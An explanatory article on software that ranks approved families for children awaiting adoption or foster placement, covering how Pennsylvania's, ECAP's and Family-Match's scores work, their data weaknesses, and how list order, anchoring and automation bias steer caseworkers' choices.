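# Software That Recommends Families to Child Welfare Caseworkers: How Rankings Shape Decisions and What Oversight Can Catch

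## How a child in care is matched with a family and where software enters

Adoption from foster care is the legal process through which a child in state custody becomes a permanent member of a new family. In the United States, this process is run by child welfare agencies, which are either public departments or nonprofit organisations under contract to the state. An agency employee called a caseworker acts for the child and looks for a family. Some agencies give caseworkers software that compares the child's record with the records of approved families. The software assigns each pairing a number, called the match score, and shows the caseworker a ranked list of families in order of that score. It only recommends families, and people at the agency make the choice through a procedure that would exist without the software.

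### The children and the wait

The federal Children's Bureau counted 328,947 children in foster care on 30 September 2024, and for 70,421 of them the agency's plan was adoption (*The AFCARS Dashboard*, 2024). *Search and Matching for Adoption from Foster Care* (Dierks, Olberg and colleagues, 2021) describes such children as waiting for adoptive placements, which is the usual phrase. The Bureau no longer uses it. Its page *Data and Statistics* explains that "waiting to be adopted" is not an official designation, and that the Bureau now counts children with a plan of adoption separately from children who are "legally free", whose parents have no parental rights left. Only 34,809 of the 70,421 were legally free, so roughly half of the children "waiting" could not yet be adopted. The 2025 dashboard showed 331,747 children in care, 67,249 with a plan of adoption and 46,308 legally free.

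Most children adopted from care never need a caseworker to search for strangers to adopt them. Of the 43,380 children adopted in the 2025 fiscal year, 42% were adopted by their foster parents, 33% by relatives, 10% by other kin and 6% by other non-relatives. The relationship was not recorded for the rest. The 6% probably understates how often caseworkers search. AdoptUSKids notes in *Completing a home study* that a child who moves in with a family to be adopted legally remains in foster care for some months. Some of the foster parents in the federal count may therefore be families that a caseworker searched for.

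Children who do need a search wait a long time. Dierks and colleagues identified in federal records 9,544 Florida children who had a termination order and needed a search after October 2014. Among those who remained in the system, 16.1% had a finalised adoption within one year of the order, 38.0% within two years and 49.0% within three. The share among all the children was lower, at 27.2% by the end of the records in 2021, partly because the records miss later adoptions and partly because some children leave care by other routes, such as reaching adulthood. The sample also includes a few children who already had a family lined up at the time of the order, which slightly raises the percentages.

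### From the court order to the pool of families

Suppose a Florida judge has just ended the parental rights of both parents of a nine-year-old boy who uses a wheelchair. The agency will usually have tried to return him to his parents first. With some exceptions, federal law requires the agency to ask a court to end parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. If no relative or current foster parent will adopt the boy, the agency begins looking for an adoptive family after the judge's order.

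The pool of families he might join consists of those that have already completed a home study, the written assessment a family must pass before an agency can place a child with it. Florida law requires the study to include, at a minimum, an interview, a check of the abuse registry and criminal records, a look at the physical home, an assessment of the family's finances, and proof that the parents have had counselling and education about adoption. According to Dierks and colleagues, most agencies also include the family's daily routines, neighbourhood, experience with children, and reasons for adopting, as well as the assessing caseworker's recommendation about which children the family would suit.

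Usually someone wrote all of this before anyone had the boy in mind. It may also be out of date, although home studies expire after a year. The national photolisting service AdoptUSKids warns families, in *Being matched with a child*, that many caseworkers make "paper matches", deciding from the files without knowing the family or the child in person. Software that draws on those files has the same gaps, so if the home study omits the ramp that the family built last spring, the score won't reflect it.

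### Two ways to search

In a **family-driven search**, the agency announces the child, typically by emailing a brief description to every approved family, and interested families respond. The caseworker lists those who reply, drops the obvious mismatches (for the boy, a house full of stairs), then reads home studies and holds interviews to assess the rest. The workload depends on how many families reply, which the caseworker can't control. An adoptions manager in Florida told Dierks and colleagues that the agency dreaded announcing a "cute" young child because dozens or even hundreds of families would write in, and each needed thorough consideration and an individual answer.

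The manager traced this burden to a state rule. The rule, *Case Reviews* in the Florida Administrative Code, requires a team of at least three people to meet every 45 days and identify possible families for each child who has none. The team must rate each of these families against the child's needs, using a scale with a written key. The rule does not explicitly require a reply to every applicant. The manager seems to have based this reading as much on experience as on the rule's text, since families who heard nothing had complained to the governor's office or on social media.

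Practice elsewhere is looser. AdoptUSKids tells families that caseworkers receive dozens of inquiries about very young children with few special needs and are unlikely to request a full home study from everyone who inquires. Caseworkers make the first cut from a family profile or cover sheet, so they already sort families quickly and on little information, whether or not they use software.

If nobody responds to the boy's announcement, he stays in foster care and the agency advertises him again later. In the 2025 fiscal year, 15,030 young people left care through emancipation, meaning they left as legal adults without being adopted, gaining a guardian or returning home.

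The process is also hard on families. Dierks and colleagues quote an adoptive father who spent more than two years setting his hopes on one child after another, each time learning 30 to 45 days later that the agency had chosen someone else. He found his son within a couple of weeks of joining a platform on which caseworkers contact families first. This is a single testimonial from a satisfied user, but whenever a popular child is announced, every interested family except one is turned down, as he was.

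In a **caseworker-driven search**, the caseworker picks families from the pool and contacts them one after another, without a broad announcement. If a family declines or proves unsuitable, she contacts the next. If a family is reasonable but not ideal, she may invite others before deciding. This avoids the large number of replies that a broad announcement of a popular child would bring. For a child with unusual needs, she can go directly to the families most likely to cope. When she runs out of eligible families, the search stops until enough new ones have joined the pool, and in that respect a hard-to-place child is no better off than with a broad announcement.

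The caseworker still has to decide whom to call, and she may be doing this for dozens of children. Dierks and colleagues cite research from 2009 that found caseworkers often handled twice as many cases as they ideally should. They report that some caseworkers rely on scores and recommendations, some on families they or their colleagues know, and some on their own rules of thumb. They acknowledge that this kind of search concentrates the choice in one person, along with that person's biases, whereas an open announcement lets families come forward whom the caseworker would never have thought of. Under either approach, any qualified family can still apply for the boy, but only if it knows about him. If the caseworker calls down a ranked list and stops at the fourth name, the family in twentieth place will probably never hear of him.

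### Investigation, committee, placement

Once a family is interested, the caseworker has to find out whether it suits the child by contacting the family, reading the home study closely, and conducting interviews. This step is called the family investigation, and it is unrelated to an inquiry into abuse or neglect.

Under the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C13.5 Matching an Adoptive Family with a Waiting Child*, a specialist forwards an interested family's home study to the child's caseworker within three working days. If the family looks promising, the caseworker discusses its availability and suitability with the worker who knows it. A review committee reads the home study, records its comments on a form, and makes its selection within 15 working days of receiving the study. The family then receives a summary of the child's history with identifying details removed, can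 ask for more information, and has time to decide whether to accept. If everyone still agrees, they hold a conference to plan the placement.

The formal decision-maker varies by state. In the Florida practice that Dierks and colleagues describe, a committee of the caseworker, supervisors and other staff makes investigation and matching decisions, and it does not have to follow scores or recommendations. If the agency turns down an interested family because it prefers another, a separate five-person committee must review the case. In Oregon, the caseworker generally consults a supervisor and then identifies up to three potential families, under *Oregon Administrative Rule 413-120-0760*. An Adoption Decision Specialist, a department employee who attends the committee meeting where families are presented, must make the final selection by the end of the next business day, according to the rule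 on *Adoption Placement Selection, Notification, and Documentation*.

Under Oregon's limit of three, a committee that carefully compares the home studies can correct a poor ordering of those three families, but it can't choose a fourth that would have been better, because it never sees that family's file. Whatever shaped the shortlist, whether a score or a colleague's suggestion, has already excluded nearly every other family.

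The boy moves in before the adoption is final. The state keeps legal custody for some months, and Florida requires at least three months in the home first. During that time, people learn things that weren't in the files. The Romanian interview study *We thought we were stronger than we were* distinguishes "theoretical matching", which uses recorded data about the child and the applicants, from "practical matching", which happens when they meet. Its seven participants had all begun an adoption that then broke down. Such a small study in another country can't establish a failure rate, but its distinction also applies to matching software. The software works on records, so it can't detect a mismatch that appears only when the child and family meet, and correcting the mistake then means moving the child again.

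### When the placement has to happen today

Foster placement also pairs a child with a household, but there is less time to find one. When an agency removes a child from home in the afternoon, the child needs a bed that night. The caseworker looks for a licensed home with room and a family willing to take the child, and has to leave much of the checking of fit until after the move. The British review *Factors associated with outcomes for looked-after children and young people* contrasts emergency placements with planned entries and moves, where a social worker may have a range of options, depending on availability.

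Often there is no pool of families to rank. The Children's Bureau recorded that 43% of the 175,008 children who entered care in the 2025 fiscal year went first to relatives or kin, and that 26% of all entrants went to relatives or kin who had no foster licence.

An adoption search allows weeks to look into a single family, plus a committee meeting and a trial period in the home, so someone has a chance to notice if the top family on a ranked list is a bad choice. In an emergency foster placement, the caseworker has time for little more than a few telephone calls, so the list would come close to being the decision. Evidence about one setting therefore may not apply to the other.

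### Where software enters

Software can take over four pieces of this work: filtering, scoring, ordering and contacting.

Filtering removes families from view. For the boy, a caseworker might exclude everyone beyond a certain distance and everyone who has said they want a child under six. Mistakes here are hard to spot because a wrongly excluded family doesn't appear on the screen. Scoring then estimates how well each remaining family fits, usually by comparing the child's record with what the family has said it wants or can manage. Lindner's *The U.S. Foster Care System* describes a Pennsylvania tool in which staff could adjust the weight of each factor and the search distance for each child. Ordering turns the scores into a list, which hides how close they were because two families a fraction of a point apart still appear as first and second.

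Once there is a list, the next step is to contact families on it by telephone or email. Software could in principle send the invitations itself, but on the Florida platform that Dierks and colleagues studied, caseworkers contacted the families. The platform gave caseworkers a searchable, ranked database of families and did not automate matching decisions.

Dierks and colleagues report that the Pennsylvania agency uses only family-driven search. Lindner classes the agency's ranking tool with caseworker-driven search, but Dierks and colleagues are in a better position to know because two of them helped design the tool. A ranking can be useful in both kinds of search. A caseworker can use it to decide which of two hundred replies to read first, or which families to call when none have replied.

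### Agreement, deference and automation bias

Caseworkers who use a good list should often choose families near the top. This pattern can have several different causes and is not by itself a sign of a problem.

The list for the boy might put family A first and family B fifth. One caseworker reads both files, talks to both families and prefers A. She agrees with the software for her own reasons, and her agreement is justified. A second caseworker does the same, concludes that B would suit him better, and proposes A anyway because of the score. This is **deference**, which means following a recommendation that one's own judgement of the same facts would have rejected. The boy still benefits from her deference if the scores predict better than she does for children like him. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 article on the same problem in medicine, ties appropriate reliance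 to understanding what a system can and cannot do, which is different from trusting it more.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to act on a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. If family A is a poor choice and the caseworker proposes it because it came first, she makes a commission error. If the software dropped family B over an old address and she never looks for it, she makes an omission error. The omission error involves no deference, because she never formed a view of B that she could have set aside.

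Some writers treat deference and automation bias as the same thing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, uses "automation bias" to mean deference to automated aids. Distinguishing them helps because they require different evidence. To identify deference, one needs to know what the caseworker thought before she saw the list, or would have thought without it, whereas identifying automation bias requires knowing that the advice was wrong.

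*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants wrote prescriptions with or without computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to flag a real error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no system at all. This evidence is indirect, because prescribing has little in common with choosing a family, but it shows how the same tool can both help and harm. The researchers could measure both effects because they knew the correct prescription and had a comparison without alerts. A child welfare agency sees only how a child gets on with the family it chose, so it can't find out how the child would have got on with another.

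## How matching software scores and orders families

The simplest match scores compare a child's record with what families have said they would accept. A second method compares the child's needs with what caregivers can handle, and a third uses questionnaires to predict whether a particular child and family would stay together. Products mix these methods, but a spreadsheet at the Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange mainly uses the first, a program called ECAP the second, and a platform called Family-Match the third.

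Researchers have published little about matching software. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 papers and agency reports in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare*. Twenty-eight were about predicting the risk of future maltreatment, 15 about recommending a type of placement, such as a foster home or a residential centre, and only two about matching children with foster parents. Two of the 50 used data on foster parents' preferences, and one used data on their training. The review couldn't count tools that agencies or companies keep private, so it is a better guide to the research than to what agencies have installed.

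### Stated preferences: the Pennsylvania spreadsheet

The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange is a state-funded service for children whose counties have had trouble finding them a family. *The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange Improves Its Matching Process* (Slaugh, Akan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the exchange's scoring rule in full. The exchange's matching tool compares about 78 pairs of answers from the child's registration form and each family's. Managers gave each pair a weight of 100, 10 or 1, depending on how important they thought it was. Age, gender, race and physical disability each have a weight of 100, serious behaviour problems at school have a weight of 10, and asthma has a weight of 1.

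For every attribute that applies to the child, a family earns the full weight if its answer is compatible, half the weight if it answered "will consider", and otherwise nothing. The score is the family's points divided by the points possible for that child:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of attribute $k$, and $m_k$ is 1, ½ or 0 depending on the family's answer. Both sums include only attributes the child is known to have. If the child has no history of seizures, or nobody has recorded whether there is one, seizures are left out of the calculation.

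In the paper's example, a family earns 384 of 425 possible points for a 13-year-old girl, a score of 90.35%. Age, race and gender account for 300 of the 425 points. The girl has a history of abuse and was exposed to drugs before birth. The family is not approved for a child with either history, but loses only 10 points for each.

A refusal lowers a family's score, but the formula doesn't remove any family from the list, though staff can restrict the search by county. The formula also has no rule for breaking ties, which are likely because so many answers earn full marks. When Slaugh and colleagues ran the tool to pick five families per child, they kept any that tied.

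The exchange's coordinators run the spreadsheet, and the caseworker receives five to ten families to consider. The redesigned tool also gives subtotals by category and a report for the matching committee that compares the child and family on each attribute. Committee members who read the report can see the two missing approvals behind the 90%, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

Managers first set the weights by judgement. Slaugh and colleagues then checked them against the outcomes of 1,514 children. Of the ten characteristics with the strongest significant links to poor outcomes, managers had put five in the lowest weight class, including difficulty obeying rules and a wish for contact with siblings. The managers then raised almost all the significant negative factors to 100 points. Because the analysis used only the children's characteristics, it identified children who are hard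 to place but did not establish that a family's answers on those same points decide whether a match works.

### One child, three families

Suppose the nine-year-old boy who uses a wheelchair also has asthma and serious behaviour problems at school. Leaving gender and race aside, four attributes count, and they are worth up to 211 points in total under the original weights.

| Family | Age 9 (100) | Physical disability (100) | Behaviour at school (10) | Asthma (1) | Score |
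|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in range: 100 | approved: 100 | unacceptable: 0 | acceptable: 1 | 201/211 = 95.3% |
| B | in range: 100 | approved: 100 | will consider: 5 | will consider: 0.5 | 205.5/211 = 97.4% |
| C, as recorded | range ends at 8: 0 | approved: 100 | acceptable: 10 | acceptable: 1 | 111/211 = 52.6% |
| C, brought up to date | in range: 100 | approved: 100 | acceptable: 10 | acceptable: 1 | 211/211 = 100% |

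Family C gave its age range three years ago and would now be happy to adopt a nine-year-old. The software ranks the families B, A, C from the recorded answers, but would rank them C, B, A if that one answer were corrected. A caseworker could learn of the change by calling family C, but one who starts at the top of the list has little reason to call.

The lower weights barely affect a family's score. Family A has ruled out any child with serious behaviour problems at school, but it scores only about two percentage points lower than a family that would consider one.

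### Needs and capacities: ECAP

TFI Family Services, a Kansas child welfare agency, developed ECAP (Every Child a Priority) for foster placements, and Foster Care Technologies now sells it. The software lets staff compare a child's needs and characteristics with caregivers' qualities and preferences, according to the University of Kansas' *KU-backed software expanding to match children, adoptive families* (2019). KU Innovation Park's *On a mission to improve the lives of children in foster care* lists these needs as behavioural, medical, psychological and physical. Maine took on a version for adoption in 2019.

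Part of the calculation probably happens before the software compares any homes. In *Assessing Risk of Placement Instability to Aid Foster Care Placement Decision Making*, Moore, McDonald and Cronbaugh-Auld (2016) studied a child assessment that sets the appropriate level of care within a web-based matching system. That system is most likely ECAP, since Moore and McDonald also evaluated ECAP for TFI. A level of care is a broad band of support, such as an ordinary foster home, a specialised foster home with more training or, near the top, a residential treatment centre. The researchers compared placements inside the indicated level with placements outside it, so staff could evidently depart from the level.

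The aim is a stable placement, one that the child doesn't have to leave. In *Our Most Valuable Resource* (Trenary, 2024), Paul Epp, who runs the company, says that ECAP concentrates on the factors that evidence links to placement and ignores the rest, because workers often decide late at night with little information. Agency staff enter data about the child and the families, and the program returns lists they can filter. Staff then choose a home, record the choice and later see how the placement worked out. Epp mentioned artificial intelligence as a future opportunity for child welfare technology, not as a component of ECAP. Public accounts of the product give no formula, weights or rule for ties.

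Some states document what their lists contain. Tennessee's match score is the percentage of a child's characteristics that a home can meet, according to Tennessee DCS's *Match Score Information* (the help page mistakenly inverts the fraction). The screen shows a "Yes" or "No" for each characteristic. A home that breaks a state placement standard stays visible, with a warning that names the exception someone would have to approve. Ohio's system is stricter at the first step, matching only providers with the proper credentials and an approved status, according to Ohio SACWIS's *Match a provider service with a client*.

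The order of a list may not reflect how well each option fits the child. A Georgia tool for finding agencies and residential institutions filters providers by the child's characteristics, then sorts them by their latest quarterly performance grade, according to GA+SCORE's *MATCH! E-Tool*. Two very different children whose searches return the same providers would get them in the same order, so a worker would be wrong to read first place as "best for this child."

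### Predicted fit: Family-Match

Family-Match belongs to Adoption-Share, a nonprofit in Georgia. Its founder, Thea Ramirez, recruited Gian Gonzaga, who had managed algorithms at the dating site eharmony. *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?* (Ho and Burke, 2023) reports that he and Heather Setrakian, another former eharmony employee, worked on the model. Eharmony was not involved.

For Family-Match, adults answer a questionnaire about their personalities, marriage and expectations, and caseworkers complete an assessment of the child's earlier foster placements, behaviour and resilience. In an interview in Dell's *Improving the adoption process with new connective technology*, Ramirez said that the algorithm uses 23 attributes. She said that it doesn't sort parents or children into better and worse, and that the chance of success depends on how the attributes combine. The Pennsylvania formula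 adds up attributes one at a time, so it can't represent, for example, that a very orderly household suits one anxious child and overwhelms another.

Combinations of attributes are harder to learn from data, though. Twenty-three attributes form 253 possible pairs, and at the time of the interview Florida had finalised 375 adoptions through the platform. Even if every outcome were known, the designers could hardly tell from so few cases which pairs matter, so they would have to rely heavily on earlier research about families. They say their questions cover traits that research has linked to parents' success.

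The software produces a "relational fit" score for each child and family. Slides in the National Governors Association's *Leveraging Innovative Technologies in Human Services*, from 2022, show it offering a caseworker families that have a high score and whose preferences the child meets. The caseworker can see these families on a map, review them and contact any of them. Stated preferences work as a filter here, whereas in Pennsylvania they earn points. Such a filter would remove family C from the boy's list because of the family's old age range. Adoption-Share has not published how the software orders families with equal scores.

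Families can also complete the questionnaire before their home study. When Georgia began a pilot in 2021, families could register even if they were only interested in adoption or still in training, according to the Georgia Division of Family & Children Services' *Adoption-Matching Pilot Launches in Georgia* (2021). A fit score for such a family would be based on what the family reported about itself, before any caseworker had visited.

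### Old answers, strategic answers and blanks

Family C's problem is probably common. Pennsylvania's managers estimated that about 1,000 families were available at any time, with 282 joining each year. Slaugh and colleagues calculated from these figures that families stayed about three and a half years on average. Unless someone regularly asks families to update their preferences, many of those in the database will be years old.

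Some answers are inaccurate from the day the family gives them. In Pennsylvania, families could hear about a child and decline over a telephone hotline, so a family lost little by ticking "acceptable" for everything and gained more offers. Even honest families may use the ratings differently, with one marking "acceptable" what another marks "will consider". Applicants in British Columbia have another reason to overstate what they would accept, because those unwilling to consider enough risk factors may not qualify to adopt, according to the Belonging Network's *Adopt BC Kids adoption matchmaking demystified*.

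When families overstate what they will accept, the same few rank highest for many children. Slaugh and colleagues listed the five highest-scoring families (plus ties) for every active child, without limiting distance, and found that only 7.7% of families appeared on any list. They then gave extra credit for narrow preferences on age, race and gender. For a girl, a family that asked for a girl would now outscore one that answered "either", even though the second family is no worse a match for her. This raised the number of families on at least one list by 41%, to roughly 11% of the pool. Managers also decided to wait 30 days before recommending the same family again. Both changes spread recommendations across more families, but neither makes the ranking more accurate.

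Children's records contain exaggerations too. Pennsylvania staff had seen children given labels such as "fire starter" for harmless behaviour. This is one reason the redesigned tool lets staff change the weights for a particular child.

Missing data can also reverse the order. Suppose nobody has recorded the boy's behaviour problems at school. The software drops those 10 points from the total, as if he had no such problems. Family A, the only family unwilling to accept a child with them, now ranks first with 201 out of 201, just ahead of family B at 99.8%. If a family leaves a question blank, however, its score falls as if it had refused, because the formula awards no points for the answer but still counts the possible points in the total.

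The sorted list doesn't show which scores are based on little information. In the mathematical model of adoption search by Dierks and colleagues, caseworkers do best by contacting families in descending order of value, but every family in the model has the same chance of proving suitable when investigated. Dierks and colleagues acknowledge that a different order may be better when there is more uncertainty. A caseworker might reasonably call a family with a slightly lower score first if she knows its file is complete and recent.

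### Willing, able and suitable

The Pennsylvania score mostly measures whether a family would agree to take a child. This can help caseworkers avoid wasting time on calls to families who will refuse, but it doesn't establish that a family would cope with the placement.

Slaugh and colleagues' computer simulation of the exchange shows how easily the two are confused. They compared a search on a single attribute, either age or special needs, with a ranking that used full information about families' preferences, including how much each family cared about age relative to special needs. The fuller ranking raised the simulated adoption rate by 4.0 to 11.3 percentage points. Part of the gain came from proposing children who fell outside a limit that the family had stated but cared less about. Between 13.1% and 14.7% of the resulting adoptions involved a child with more special needs than the family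 had said it would accept, compared with 5.8% to 6.8% under the single-attribute search. The researchers assumed that families willing to accept more special needs were better able to care for a child who had them, and by that measure some of the extra adoptions were poorer matches. They suggested that the exchange offer such families more training.

Family-Match uses separate markers for relational fit, capacity to meet specific needs and willingness. This lets a caseworker notice when a family is willing and compatible but has no experience of, for example, lifting a child from a wheelchair. The separation helps less if the caseworker sorts families by one marker and reads from the top.

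The Pennsylvania score explicitly includes race. A family whose racial preference fits the child earns 100 points, the same as for being approved to adopt a child with a physical disability. The extra credit for narrow preferences also applies to race, so a family that prefers children of one race can outscore an equally capable family that is open to any child. Lindner notes that under the Multiethnic Placement Act of 1994, race, colour and national origin can no longer be reasons for delaying a placement.

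Removing the race field wouldn't necessarily stop race from affecting the order. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a limit on distance partly selects by race. Income can affect the order directly or through stand-ins such as a spare bedroom. Saxena and colleagues found four papers that used foster parents' characteristics, such as income and occupation, as predictors. How much such factors change a family's rank in ECAP or Family-Match is unknown.

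### Why past placements can't settle the order

One remedy for arbitrary weights is to adjust them based on how placements turn out. Adoption-Share told the National Governors Association that it follows its placements to learn what predicts success. It had concluded that parents' experience and expectations contributed heavily to breakdowns, and it planned to add both to a second version of the algorithm. Epp likewise wants more agencies to use ECAP so that their recorded placements can improve it.

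Such learning runs into the problem of **selective labels**, because an agency never finds out how a child would have fared with the families it passed over. Suppose an agency has records of 200 placements. Of the 160 with parents who had raised children before, 136 (85%) lasted. Of the 40 with first-time parents, 36 (90%) lasted. A model trained on these records will score first-time parents slightly higher. If the agency tests the model on another batch of its past placements, the predictions will probably hold up.

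However, the caseworkers had picked those 40 couples from several hundred first-time applicants because they were exceptionally impressive in interviews, which the database doesn't include. When the software moves ordinary first-time parents to the top of the list, it applies the 90% rate to people the caseworkers would have turned down. Their true rate might be 90% or 60%, and testing on past placements can't show which, because every family in those placements had passed the same interviews.

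A model can also be accurate because it predicts which children will do well, but this doesn't help it rank families for a particular child. One of Slaugh and colleagues' statistical models correctly classified 75% of children's outcomes as positive or not, compared with about 60% for guessing "positive" every time. But it used no information about families, so it would give every family in the state the same score for any one child. A developer who reports that a model predicts outcomes well therefore has to show that it can also predict how the same child's outcomes would differ between families. This is hard to show because an agency almost never observes the same child in two comparable families.

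Extra effort by staff can distort the records too. Four severe behavioural needs, including cruelty to animals, showed no significant link to poor outcomes in the Pennsylvania data. Slaugh and colleagues suspected that managers had worked harder to find families for children with these needs, so they did not recommend lowering the weights. Software that reset its own weights from the same data might have given cruelty to animals very little weight and begun recommending families who can't manage it.

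When a committee judges two families equally suitable for a child, it could draw lots for which to approach first and record the scores and the results. Over many children, this would give the agency better evidence of whether higher-scoring families do better, at least among those the committee was willing to approve.

### What developers have published and what they keep private

Pennsylvania's tool is the most open of the three. Its formula, weights and analysis of children's outcomes are public, so anyone can recompute a score. Its evidence on ranking is weaker. Slaugh and colleagues had no data linking families' stated preferences to what they actually accepted, so their simulation relied on assumptions about how families would decide. It also counted adoptions without tracking how long they lasted. The exchange began recording the results of its recommendations only because of the project.

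For ECAP, the study by Moore and colleagues related the child assessment to placement stability, and the University of Kansas also reports fewer moves among children placed with the program's help. Stability is the right outcome to measure, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the list's order. Children could move less because the program steers them to the correct level of care, even if its ranking of families within that level were no better than chance.

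Adoption-Share calls its assessments and matching system proprietary. It advertises a 60% improvement in placement stability "over the national average" for Family-Match, and 30% fewer disruptions in the platform's second version. The accompanying note attributes the result to an analysis by Setrakian and Gonzaga, who designed the model, and describes the comparison as one with a "minimum baseline disruption rate". A minimum baseline is not the same as a national average, and the note doesn't give the value of either, the number of placements or the length of follow-up. Ramirez has said the score can predict long-term success. An Associated Press investigation, carried in FBC News' *Inspired by online dating, AI tool for adoption matchmaking* (2023), found that she had overstated the algorithm's capabilities to government officials.

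## How an ordered list steers the person who reads it

The order of a list can change which family a caseworker chooses, even when the families' files stay the same. The **position effect** is how much an option's chance of being chosen changes because of its place in the list alone. Researchers have measured it in web search and fingerprint comparison, and have measured related effects of computer advice in face recognition and hiring. This evidence is indirect for adoption. Most of these tasks have a right answer that an experimenter can check, but nobody can check whether a child went to the best possible family.

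### Attention, anchoring and early stopping

In the list for the nine-year-old boy, family B is first with 97.4%, family A is second with 95.3%, and family C, whose age range is out of date, is third with 52.6%.

The order of the list affects what gets the caseworker's attention. The caseworker may never open family C's file, and in that case nothing in it can help the family.

The scores may also affect how the caseworker reads the files she does open, an effect called **anchoring**. For example, Family B "will consider" a child with serious behaviour problems at school. She may read this as openness if the family's score is 97%, but as reluctance if it is 60%.

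Or she may call family B, find it acceptable and end the search, even though she would have preferred family A if she had read on. This is **early stopping**, a form of what psychologists call "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. It can be reasonable, because the boy stays in foster care while she investigates more families. It does harm when the list is poorly ordered and a much better family is a few places down.

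### The examination model

Research on web search offers a simple way to separate the effect of a place from the merit of whatever occupies it. In the **examination model**, a reader chooses an option only if she examines its position and then accepts what she finds there:

$$P(\text{choose family } f \text{ at position } k) = e_k \times a_f$$

Here $e_k$ is the chance that the caseworker opens the file at position $k$, and $a_f$ is the chance that she accepts family $f$ after reading its file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she opens the first file 95% of the time and the fifth 20% of the time. After reading a family's file, she accepts a strong family 60% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time.

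| | In first place | In fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Strong family | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% |
| Weaker family | 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% | 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% |

If the software lists a weaker family first and a stronger one fifth, caseworkers choose the weaker family more than twice as often as the stronger one. A better file can't make up for the lower position, because even a family that every caseworker would accept after reading its file would be chosen no more than 20% of the time when listed fifth.

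An agency's records show only how often caseworkers choose a family, which is the chance that they open its file multiplied by the chance that they choose it once they have. A family chosen 12% of the time from fifth place may be a strong candidate whose file few caseworkers open (20% × 60%) or a weak one whose file many open (60% × 20%). Moving the same family to different places on the list can distinguish these explanations. If caseworkers choose it 57% of the time from first place and 12% from fifth, the family hasn't changed, so they must open its file about one-fifth as often when it is listed fifth.

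Early stopping complicates the model, because the chance of reaching a position then depends on the families above it. For a reader who works down the list and stops at the first acceptable family,

$$e_k = (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_{k-1})$$

Suppose a reader goes through five equally good families in order, has a 30% chance of accepting each one she reaches, and stops at the first she accepts. She chooses them 30%, 21%, 14.7%, 10.3% and 7.2% of the time, in order from the top. The first family is chosen about four times as often as the fifth, even though she judges every file she reads correctly. If the top four families are weaker, with a 10% chance each, she reaches the fifth file 66% of the time instead of 24%. Readers therefore partly correct for a visibly bad top of the list by reading further, but a mediocre top is more dangerous because it gives them less reason to continue.

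Anchoring affects how likely a caseworker is to accept a family after reading its file. Suppose caseworkers read the first file on the list 95% of the time. If a high score raises the weaker family's chance of acceptance from 30% to 40%, its chance of being selected from first place rises from 28.5% to 38%. When an experiment changes a family's position and score together, researchers can't tell whether caseworkers read the file more often or judged it more kindly. To find out, they have to vary the score and the position separately, or record which files caseworkers open.

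### Telling deference from agreement

An agency might report that its caseworkers chose the software's top family in 82 of 100 searches. That figure alone can't show whether they deferred to the software, as two imaginary offices illustrate. In both, caseworkers write down which family they prefer before seeing the recommendation, and those who already agree with the software never change their minds.

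| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own first choice matches the software's | 70 | 40 |
| Own first choice differs | 30 | 60 |
| Switches to the software's choice | 12 | 42 |
| Final choices that match the software's | 82 | 82 |
| Switch rate | 12/30 = 40% | 42/60 = 70% |

The **switch rate** is the share of cases in which a person who initially disagrees with the recommendation then adopts it. Both offices follow the software equally often, but the recommendation changes 12 decisions in one and 42 in the other.

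A score may lead a caseworker to reread a file and notice something she had missed. She may then prefer that family for her own reasons, so even a switch doesn't prove deference. People may also defend an answer they have committed to, in which case the experiment would understate how much they defer in ordinary work. The method needs a short list, because a caseworker can form a view of five families before she sees their scores, but not of a thousand.

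A researcher can test whether the order of a list affects caseworkers' choices by giving different caseworkers the same files in different orders. If how often they choose a family depends on its place in the list, the order has had an effect. The researcher doesn't need to ask anyone for a first opinion or know which family is best.

In a third design, the researcher deliberately makes the software's advice wrong in some cases and measures **accuracy when the software is wrong**, the share of those cases that people still get right. The researcher also needs a comparison with people who handle the same cases without advice, because software often fails on cases that people find hard too. The prescribing experiment with correct and incorrect alerts included this comparison.

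Suppose people are right 70% of the time unaided, 85% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. If a share $p$ of the advice is wrong, the tool changes overall accuracy by

$$15(1-p) - 25p = 15 - 40p$$

percentage points. It helps by 11 points when 10% of its advice is wrong and does harm once the share exceeds 37.5%. A child welfare agency can't do this sum, since it doesn't know how often its top family is the wrong one. It could still test caseworkers on gross errors, such as a family with a high score whose home study rules out a child in a wheelchair. A good result would not establish that they also notice when the second family is somewhat better than the first.

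### When the best option moves down the list

The cleanest way to test the effect of position is to reverse a good list. In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) had 30 science undergraduates in Dublin answer 16 computer science questions using what the students believed was Google. It was an imitation built by the researchers, which returned some lists in Google's order and others in reverse.

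In the normal lists, 70% of first clicks went to the result that Google ranked highest. When that result was at the bottom, its share fell to 10%. The share for the result that Google ranked tenth rose from 2% at the bottom to 41% at the top. The students could presumably have told which results were better, because 14 others who ranked the same results in shuffled order agreed closely with Google.

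Under the simple examination model, each position has a fixed chance of being examined, so every result should lose the same proportion of its clicks when it moves from the top of the list to the bottom. In these data, however, the best result kept about one seventh of its clicks and the worst only about one twentieth. Early stopping would explain the difference. When the worst result was at the bottom, most readers would have stopped at the good results above it, but in the reversed list more of them would have continued past the poor results and reached the best one.

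Keane and colleagues lean towards this explanation rather than blind trust in Google. Two of them had found the same bias in plain text lists of results that didn't carry the search engine's name. If they are right, a caseworker who doesn't trust the matching software may still favour the families at the top of its list, just because she starts there.

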